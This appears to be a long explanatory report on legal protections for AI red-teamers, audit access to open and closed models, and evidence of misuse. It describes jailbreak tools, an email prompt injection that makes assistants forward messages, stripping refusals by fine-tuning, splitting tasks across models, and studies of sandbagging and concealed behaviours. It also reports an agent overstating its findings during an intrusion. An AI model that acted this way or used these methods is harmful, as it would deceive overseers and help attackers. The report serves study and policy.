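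Adoption does not change which systems are in scope. A company could display the badge while listing only its website, leaving testers who attack its chatbot unprotected. The promise also covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the bookshop adopted it and built its chatbot on Claude, a tester could attack the shop's own filter without fear of being sued by the shop, but Anthropic would have promised nothing. The exemptions from the terms may help a suspended tester, but HackerOne's announcement contains no explicit commitment to keep accounts open.

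The announcement names no AI developer that had adopted the standard. It lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but a customer can buy other services without adopting the standard.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed promise to outside evaluators. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. A signatory can skip this for a model it can show is as safe as one already assessed.

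Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. Evaluators keep this protection if they follow the company's disclosure procedure and don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The code gives evaluators much more freedom to publish than the nondisclosure agreement in Anthropic's bug bounty does.

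The code thus offers both safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but to fewer people. The developer publishes selection criteria and chooses the evaluators, so a student who jailbreaks a model without applying gets neither. The access is also for studying "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so the researcher with 200 pairs of job applications would have trouble qualifying.

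### Would attackers hide behind a safe harbor?

A criminal could claim to be a researcher and cite a safe harbor if caught, which is also the objection to a research exemption in company terms. Even honest testing costs money. The Register of Copyrights noted that large volumes of unauthorised requests could burden the companies that run the servers and affect their ability to offer free or cheap services.

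Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, not who they claim to be. Anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses it and may have to justify their conduct in court. This answer works well for the promise not to sue, because that promise gives almost no benefit to thieves who already use false names.

Withdrawing protection after misuse works less well for the promise not to ban. Suppose a company exempts an account from suspension for two weeks, and its owner uses the time to collect dangerous answers and never files a report. The company can then sue, but it can't take the answers back, so it needs a way to prevent the harm rather than penalize it afterward.

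Registering researchers in advance deals with much of this problem. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers, using access keys that the developer can trace to each institution. The institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys, which gives it a reason to vet applicants. The developer would find it harder to exclude its critics because it would not choose individual testers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it could still pick only friendly institutions.

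Their alternative for companies that won't delegate approval is a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. It would leave the ordinary safeguards in place and correct mistakes afterwards. A month-long appeal may come too late for a study, but the process is open to people like Southen, an artist with no university to vouch for him.

Klyman and colleagues claim that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. This is too strong, because although some adversaries will find them, a less capable criminal might depend on a leaked or badly timed report. A better argument is that strict disclosure rules keep the added risk small while the developer learns about flaws it would otherwise miss. Under a sensible arrangement, the developer would promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules, but would exempt only registered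 testers from bans.

### Laws against supplying attack tools

Safe harbors mostly concern people who test a company's systems. Someone who writes an automated jailbreaking program and gives it to others may also have to consider laws against supplying hacking tools. The EU directive and the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, require countries to create such offences in their own law.

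| Law | What it covers | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying, offering or obtaining an article, including a program or data, for use in a computer misuse offence | Intention; for supplying or offering, a belief that criminal use is likely is enough |
| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | Producing, selling, obtaining for use or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for attacks on information systems, or passwords and access codes | Intention that someone use it for such an attack |
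| Budapest Convention (2001), Article 6 | Similar acts and tools, and also possession | Intention that someone use it for an offence |

All three depend on another offence, such as unauthorised access to a computer or interference with its operation. A jailbreaking program is a hacking tool only if its expected use is one of those offences. Making a chatbot write an insult through the user's own account probably isn't one. A program is much more clearly a hacking tool if it plants instructions in emails so that a victim's AI assistant forwards private messages to a stranger, because the stranger obtains data the victim never agreed to share.

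British law may reach further than American law on jailbreaking. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question", so a developer could argue that it consents to ordinary conversations but not to jailbreaks. In the United States, Van Buren makes it difficult to argue that access is unauthorised because of its purpose. British prosecutors would still have to prove that the jailbreaker knew the access was unauthorised, which would be easier if the terms expressly banned jailbreaking.

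The intent requirement protects most researchers under the European rules. According to its preamble, the directive requires direct intent so that countries don't criminalise tools made for legitimate purposes, such as testing a system's security. The Budapest Convention likewise excludes tools that are not for committing an offence, and gives authorised testing as an example. A team that tests without the developer's permission can't rely on that example, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the team intended someone to commit a crime.

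Section 3A is riskier for a person who publishes a tool, because believing that criminals are likely to use it can be enough for an offence. Suppose a British university publicly releases an attacker model, and an internal email predicts that fraudsters will use it to get phishing kits out of commercial chatbots and break into bank accounts. The university does not want this, but the email is evidence of what it believed. Under their guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales consider, among other things, whether people widely use a tool for legitimate purposes. An established security scanner easily meets that criterion, while a new attacker model has no record of legitimate use.

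In the United States, section 1201 also bans trafficking in circumvention tools, and the Librarian's exemptions do not apply to that ban. If the Register is right that a chatbot's safeguards do not control access to a copyrighted work, an ordinary jailbreaking program is not a circumvention tool. A court that preferred NTIA's view might rule that a program built to extract hidden instructions is one, and its author could not then use a research exemption as a defence.

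A toolmaker can lower these risks by limiting who gets the tool. If it gives an attacker model to three named laboratories, which agree in writing to test only systems they own or have permission to attack, that is good evidence that it neither intended nor expected a crime. It would be much harder to convince a British jury of this if the toolmaker posted the same weights publicly with a list of commercial chatbots they defeat.

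## What can each route show that the other cannot?

Testers with a model's weights can find out what the model is able to do and, to some extent, why, while testers who use an API can find out what a company's customers get. A model's abilities and what customers get often differ because of the safeguards around a commercial model, and testers can easily measure one but draw conclusions about the other.

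### What the weights add

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a stored copy of the weights only if the first team recorded how it ran the test. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that quantisation, hardware and software versions can all change a model's output. Customers of closed models rarely learn any of these details. The paper cites a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Outsiders can no longer rerun the GPT-3.5 part because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model.

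Weights also let a tester calculate the probability of answers that the model could have given but didn't. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but an API normally returns only the resulting text. Suppose a tester asks the bookshop's chatbot for the murderer's name 1,000 times and never gets it. They can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate all 1,000 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time. If the chatbot runs on an open-weight model, the tester can instead calculate the probability of a particular revealing sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If that probability is one in 50,000, 1,000 attempts would have had a 98% chance of missing the sentence. The total risk of a leak is higher, because other sentences would reveal the name too.

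Some APIs return probabilities for the tokens the model generated. The original GPT-3 supplied them for text chosen by the tester, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that does.

A tester can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Through an API, the auditor can only compare replies to people who say they are conservative or liberal, and might miss cases of pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program fails, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the program may have been too simple. Casper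 and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect.

Fine-tuning helps a tester estimate what a determined person could get from the model after removing its refusals. Testing with requests alone gives only a lower limit on this, because nobody can try every request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible requests of 20 tokens. As Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, that is far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Some developers fine-tune their own open-weight models this way before release.

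Tse and colleagues point out that running the model locally also suits sensitive data that must stay on particular premises. A biosecurity team could test a model for information about a pathogen without sending its questions to a provider, since the questions might reveal what the team considers dangerous. The team then has to guard the questions and answers itself.

### Does a rigorous audit need the weights?

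Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, in which they can also examine the model's weights and activations and fine-tune it. Grey-box access lies in between. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box audits because the results depend heavily on which inputs the auditors think of. Black-box auditors also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box auditors can search for failures more efficiently. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend white-box audits even for models that the public will reach only through an API.

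Two later experiments with open-weight models give this argument mixed support. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at AISI and elsewhere tested ways to catch sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. A red team trained two models to underperform and gave three others harmless but distracting habits. A second team, which did not know which was which, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly.

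The activations gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms. The team then had another 80 hours, with fine-tuning allowed, and classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Fine-tuning therefore measured these models' abilities well but was a poor test of whether they had underperformed before. The experiment involved few models and one investigating team, and models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that came to underperform in some other way.

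The other experiment is harder to reconcile with Casper and colleagues. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, used a helper model to write varied prompts and raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

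This is evidence that looking inside a model doesn't automatically make an audit better, but it doesn't show that an ordinary API would have been enough. The three winning tools count as black-box because they don't use the model's activations, though they all require control over the raw format in which text reaches the model. Commercial chat APIs often don't allow that, so a tester might need the weights to use these tools. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might get more out of the same white-box tools.

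Casper and colleagues are still right that white-box access allows more, since anyone who holds the weights can also run every black-box test. But AuditBench suggests that the extra access will help less than they hoped until auditors learn to use it.

### What only the deployed product can show

Only tests of the live product can measure the classifiers, monitoring and account bans around a closed model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves.

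A tester cannot calculate how well safeguards work together from how well each works separately. Suppose a closed model, without its classifier, would answer 300 of 1,000 prohibited requests, and the classifier, tested by itself, lets through 100 of the same 1,000. If the two fail independently, the complete product will answer about 30. It will answer 100 if the model would answer every request the classifier lets through, and none if the model would refuse them all. The tester has to send the requests to the complete product to find out the actual number.

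Someone who has tested only a bare open-weight model knows even less about the closed product, since neither of those figures comes from that product. The result may not apply even to the open-weight developer's own chat app, which can have filters that the downloadable files lack.

Monitoring and bans are harder to test than classifiers because they respond to an account's behaviour over time. A team could send prohibited requests from an approved test account and record how many it sent before the provider intervened. But the team needs permission to run this test, and if the provider has marked the account as a researcher's, its staff may respond differently from how they would to a stranger. The provider's management could avoid this by approving the test without telling the enforcement team.

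Testing the live product is a poor way to measure what the model itself can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that guardrails can obscure the model's true abilities and that rate limits may prevent testers from collecting enough replies. If a chatbot declines 50 questions about viruses, a tester learns that the safeguards worked but not how many of the questions the model could have answered, which matters if someone later finds a jailbreak.

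Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This problem affects both routes, because a series of 500 blunt requests for prohibited help looks nothing like an ordinary customer's conversation.

### When the closed product is the object of study

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates how a model behaves, compares it with other models, or explains its behaviour.

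The versioning problem is that a provider can change or withdraw a model, so a result may not apply to any model available a month later. The credit assignment problem is that nobody outside the company can tell which part of a product caused a result. A chatbot that does well at arithmetic might contain a good language model, or it might be using a calculator. The information restriction problem is that outsiders see only text, and many questions can't be answered without probabilities or activations.

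They advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible, and would let reviewers reject a paper that relies on closed models and doesn't address these problems. They make exceptions for showing that something is possible, producing answers that others can check (such as mathematical proofs), and studying how deployed systems affect people.

Misuse research often has to test the closed product itself. If a researcher wants to know whether a popular closed chatbot will write fake bank emails, testing an open-weight model would answer a different question. It matters little whether the model or the filter failed, because the claim is about the whole product and the fraud harms its victim either way. It also matters little that the researcher sees only text, since the fraudster sees only text too.

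Researchers can partly address the versioning problem by making a narrower claim. A statement such as "On May 4, the product wrote 12 of the 200 emails we requested" will still be true after the provider replaces the model. It will also still be useful, even though nobody can repeat the test on the old version. If the team keeps the replies, other researchers can check the scoring.

The objections are much stronger when researchers explain or generalise from such a result. If the same test produces four emails in November, the provider may have improved the model's training, added a classifier or changed the hidden instructions, or the researcher may have used a gateway that switched models. Attributing the improvement to better training is therefore a guess, as is drawing conclusions about language models in general from tests of a single closed chatbot.

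A company that hosts an open-weight model can serve a quantised copy without telling users, and that copy may behave differently from the original. Renting a hosted model therefore doesn't guarantee an exact version, although Michaelov and colleagues write that it resolves the versioning problem. A tester who needs one should run the weights themselves or check the hosted model against a copy they trust. Even with open weights, a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers if the test questions were in its undisclosed training data.

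### When a finding carries over to another model

Testing an open-weight model can sometimes reveal flaws in a closed one. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had begun as attacks on open models. Both closed models are now several generations old, so these cases show that attacks can transfer but are weak evidence of how often they do today.

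Che and colleagues found that, on small open models, tests that alter the model itself predicted how well unseen prompt-based attacks would work, and usually gave a more pessimistic estimate. If the result also holds for much larger models, such tests could help the developer of a closed model, who has the weights but can't foresee every jailbreak. The finding relates different tests on the same model, so an outsider can't use it to conclude that a flaw in one company's model exists in another's.

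AuditBench gives a reason to doubt that methods that work on open-weight models will also work on closed ones. The models in its main results all started from the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and differed only in their later training. On models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had then been trained not to confess, using the more effective of two methods. On that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a method's success doesn't carry over between two versions of Llama, testers shouldn't assume it will carry over to a closed model whose training is secret.

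A flaw found in one model is more likely to appear in another when the two share its cause, perhaps because one company built both from the same base or trained one on the other's outputs. It is less likely to carry over when it lies in a product's filter or hidden instructions, which another product won't share. A tester who finds a flaw in an open-weight model therefore has a good hypothesis about a closed one, but needs an authorised API test to confirm it. A failed attempt doesn't prove the closed model lacks the flaw, because a classifier may have blocked the request before it reached the model.

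### Deeper access without releasing the weights

Through structured access, a developer can let outsiders examine a closed model without giving them a copy. In one design that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors get full access to a mock version of the model and its data. They write and debug their tests on the mock version, then submit them to run on the real model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers.

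Test results can reveal a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that some combinations of internal data could let someone reconstruct part of the weights. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse some tests, but could also use it as an excuse to refuse tests that might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues suggest a formal process for settling such disputes.

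A secure research environment avoids some of this because auditors work on the developer's premises and can't take copies of the model away. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors examine nuclear sites in person. OpenAI's embedded assessments are similar, although the assessors' access varies. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an auditor can run a test without the auditor or the developer seeing the other's secrets. Everyone involved must still be online at the same time, and similar privacy tools need to become more efficient before they can routinely handle large models.

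Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels:

- **AL1** gives evaluators black-box access and basic information. It includes versions of the model without refusal training and the ability to switch classifiers off.
- **AL2** adds unrestricted fine-tuning, token probabilities and the classifiers' responses.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and detailed information about training data and internal tests.

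They consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading companies. In January 2026, they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and at the developer's discretion. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI may begin to change that. More access would also be of limited use without more time. Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the EU's code of practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

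Researchers who can't afford the hardware to study open-weight models can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US service backed by the National Science Foundation. It hosts widely used open-weight models and lets researchers examine their internal states for free. Researchers use a tool called NNsight to specify which activations to read or change, and the experiment runs on the service's processors. The European Deep Inference Fabric offers similar access. Neither service gives access to the internal states of closed models, and prompts leave the tester's own computer, so both are a poor choice for the most sensitive questions.

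The table gives the least access that could answer some common research questions.

| Research question | Least access needed | Main limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can this chatbot produce a certain kind of harmful reply at all? | A chat app or API | One success doesn't show how often it happens |
| How often does the live product answer prohibited requests? | The product's API, with permission | Applies only to the version and date tested |
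| How quickly does the provider notice and ban a misuser? | Approved accounts on the live product | Staff may treat known testers differently |
| Did the model or a classifier block a request? | An API that reports classifier decisions or can switch classifiers off | Depends on the developer's cooperation |
| How likely is one particular sentence? | Token probabilities for text the tester chooses | Leaves out other ways of saying the same thing |
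| What could the model do without its refusals? | A version without refusal training, or fine-tuning access | A weak attempt may underestimate its ability |
| What happens inside the model when it refuses? | Activations, through a shared service, structured access or the weights | Current tools can mislead |
| Will another laboratory get the same result in five years? | A stored copy of the weights, with the code and settings | Differences in hardware can still change the output |
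| Did the training data cause a behaviour? | The weights and the training data | May also require versions saved during training |
| Does a closed product share an open model's flaw? | The open model's weights and the closed product's API | A failed attempt may only show that a classifier worked |

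## What does the evidence say about misuse through each route?

The public record contains many cases of criminals, spies and propagandists using closed models, and far fewer involving open-weight ones. This is weak evidence about which kind people misuse more, because developers can monitor use on their own servers, while private copies run unmonitored. Even a well-documented case may not show how much harm the model added. Researchers use four kinds of evidence to judge that.

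| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it can prove about added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What a model can do on set tasks | That help of a certain quality exists, but not that anyone needs it or uses it |
| Controlled uplift study | How much better people do with a model than without it | That the model adds ability, for those people and those tasks |
| Recorded incident | What someone did with a model | That misuse happened, but rarely what the person would have done without the model |
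| Forecast | What someone expects to happen | Nothing by itself, though some decisions can't wait for better evidence |

### What monitoring caught and missed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known incident. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored, targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

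The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic's systems detected the sustained activity only after the campaign was under way. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts.

Claude's share of the work doesn't measure the harm it added. A well-funded state group could have hired people to do the same job, although they would have been slower. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The case is good evidence that an AI agent can do most of the work in a real intrusion, but nobody knows how many of the intrusions would have failed without one.

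In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with Claude. This case is better evidence that a chatbot can add to a criminal's abilities, because the seller probably couldn't have written the ransomware alone.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so its percentages don't measure how common misuse is among Claude's users. Its risk score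 measures how worrying an account looks, not how much damage it did.

Bans are less effective against people who use somebody else's account, because their requests reach the provider under a legitimate customer's name. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. This one person pursued 42 targets, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks.

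A classifier can also block a request without preventing further attempts. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later set up the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models.

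Blocking some requests can still reduce the help a person gets. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help mainly clerical.

Some misuse produces a lot of content but has little effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them.

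Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample. They also leave out everyone who misused Claude without being caught.

### Why misuse of open-weight models is undercounted

Anthropic's September report mentions a few cases of models running on misusers' own equipment. One actor in China used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences and connected that software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. A team in Russia was building a swarm of attack drones, each with a small language model on board to help it choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. Anthropic names neither model, but people who run a language model on their own hardware have usually downloaded an open-weight one.

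Anthropic learned of these local models because the same people also used Claude. If they had done all their work locally, neither case would have been in the report.

Without logs from the developer, investigators depend largely on luck. Police may find a model's files on a seized computer, or a criminal may boast about using it, but the victim of a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it.

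Suppose 100 fraudsters use a closed chatbot and another 100 use private copies of an open-weight model. The chatbot's provider catches 30 of the fraudsters using it, while police find the open-weight model on two seized computers. The public record will contain 15 times as many cases involving the closed model, although equal numbers of people misused each.

The number of hidden cases is unknown. Bengio and colleagues write that harms such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity is limited.

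Some criminals clearly value closed models. A Russian-speaking group described in Anthropic's September report tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if a downloadable model had served it as well. But Anthropic only sees people who try to use Claude, so we can't tell from its reports how many criminals are content with open weights.

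### Why the safeguards come off and stay off

An open-weight model comes without the filters on a provider's servers, so its main safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. Because users can change the weights, they can weaken these refusals through further training or direct edits while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers have undone a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API, where the provider can intervene.

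Developers can't recall a downloaded model, so anyone can keep an old version after a safer one is released and share altered copies of it. Toh and Jain argue that the developer's safety tests are a poor guide to the models people end up using, because nobody has to test an altered copy before sharing it. They want regulators to keep the most capable models off public download sites, which is a policy proposal rather than an experimental finding.

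### How dangerous an altered model is

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software for measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. The software multiplies the model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with, from a new set of 1,111. WMDP is a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and they are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The "safety gap" is the product after removal minus the product before.

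The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically less than 5% to up to 95%.

At those rates, the largest model's score would rise from about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05) to 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95), and the smallest model's from 0.03 to 0.52. The increase grows with model size because larger models have more knowledge that becomes available when refusals are removed. Removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but another method did no noticeable damage.

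Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but answered every question would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in the test. The score also compares a model with an altered version of itself, so a wide gap between the two doesn't show that the same knowledge was hard to find in a textbook.

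Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from its open-weight gpt-oss models and tested them before their release in August 2025.

According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang reports the study's conclusion that the release could add new biological capabilities. On this test, the release probably added little, because DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well.

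Someone with a better training method or more money might still get more out of the same weights than OpenAI did.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Some researchers train models to resist later fine-tuning. Others try to erase dangerous knowledge, so that a model can't provide it even if its refusals are removed. The results so far are discouraging. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found two tamper-resistance methods, TAR and RepNoise, relatively brittle. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings could be enough to defeat such protection. In their tampering experiments, Che and colleagues undid leading methods for erasing knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

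Developers can also leave dangerous documents out of the training data. This should be harder to reverse than refusal training, because the model never learned the material. But someone with the weights, the documents and enough computing power can add the material through further training.

A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. If removing one cost $200,000 instead of $200, most fraudsters would use something else, though a government might not. But a developer has to get the safeguard right before release.

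### How long closed models keep their lead in cyberattacks

The danger from an altered model also depends on how capable it is. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It based the estimate on two leading Chinese models and a limited set of tasks, and warned against generalising from it. The estimate can't establish how far behind open-weight models are in biology or fraud, or how they would perform against a company whose staff were actively defending against the attack.

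This lag limits how long a ban can keep an ability from someone. If the lag of six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests applied to the skills used in the espionage campaign of September 2025, the group behind the campaign could have downloaded a comparable model by about July 2026. The group would have needed hardware to run the model and time to adapt its software, but Anthropic could no longer have detected or stopped the work.

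### One misuser with two models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied a misuser who has a weak model that refuses nothing but can't do a prohibited task, and a strong model that could do the task but has safeguards that make it refuse. The misuser asks the strong model only for help that looks harmless, then uses the weak model to assemble the answers.

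A bookshop customer could do something similar by asking the shop's chatbot who owned the candlestick and who was away on Tuesday, then giving the replies to a weaker model at home that doesn't refuse to name the murderer.

Brown and colleagues define "misuse uplift" as the weak model's success rate with the strong model's help minus its success rate alone. To measure it, they needed questions that weak models get wrong and strong models refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. The weak model in these trials was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

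| Strong model | Asked directly | Best conventional jailbreak | Combined with the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The combination made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question. A conventional jailbreak worked better than the combination on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most direct questions.

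The gain with GPT-5 is smaller than it looks because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If the questions have four options, like the WMDP questions they are based on, guessing would get about 25% right, and combining the models got roughly twice that. Brown and colleagues also chose to keep questions that weak models fail, so the results don't show how often misuse would require a strong model in practice. The answer key is also a weak point because it relies on agreement among strong models.

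Misuse that required both an open-weight model and a closed one can't sensibly be counted under only one route. The closed model's provider would have a log of harmless-looking questions, and the rest of the work would have left no log.

The chikungunya platform also divided its work between models, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the permissive ones had open weights.

Brown and colleagues suggest that providers look for suspicious patterns across all of a user's requests. This seems sensible, but it requires the provider to recognise the user. The platform's operator returned under new identities, and its customers continued to reach Claude through services with zero data retention.

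### Would the person have managed without a model?

In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Brown and colleagues cite press reports that he had asked ChatGPT several questions beforehand, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The record of those questions shows that he used a chatbot, but a search engine could have answered at least some of them.

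Controlled uplift studies address this problem by including a comparison group. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search.

This is more direct evidence of added ability than any of the incidents. But a fourfold improvement could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%, and answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. Zhang also warns that the results of such trials depend heavily on the participants, the tasks and the time allowed.

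The models Zhang names, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were closed, so the trial provides little evidence about what an open-weight model would add. To find out, researchers would need another group with only an open-weight model. They would also need a group with both kinds, because Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the combination can do more than either model alone.

Developers about to release weights can't wait for incidents, so they also depend on forecasts. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI might favour cyberattackers over defenders, at least in the short term. This polling is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't measure harm.

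In November 2025, Anthropic predicted that the methods of the espionage campaign would spread, and in September 2026 it reported finding them among every class of attacker it had investigated. The prediction seems to have been right, although Anthropic both made it and kept the records used to check it. Some of those attackers would have broken into the same networks without AI, so we can't tell from even an accurate forecast of more AI-assisted attacks how many additional victims there will be.

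## What happens after a tester finds a way past the safeguards?

A tester who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually follows a routine called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the company responsible, give it a few months to fix it, and then publish. Suppose a tester discovers that a bookshop's website lets any customer read other customers' addresses. Announcing the flaw immediately would let thieves use it before the shop repairs it, but promising never to publish would give the shop little reason to hurry. A deadline protects customers for a while and still pressures the shop to act.

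The routine also works when many companies have the same flaw. If the flaw is in a shopping-cart program that a thousand shops use, the tester can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled such reports since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, explain that the centre coordinates fixes among the affected companies, arranges a publication embargo, and supports a public advisory afterwards, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

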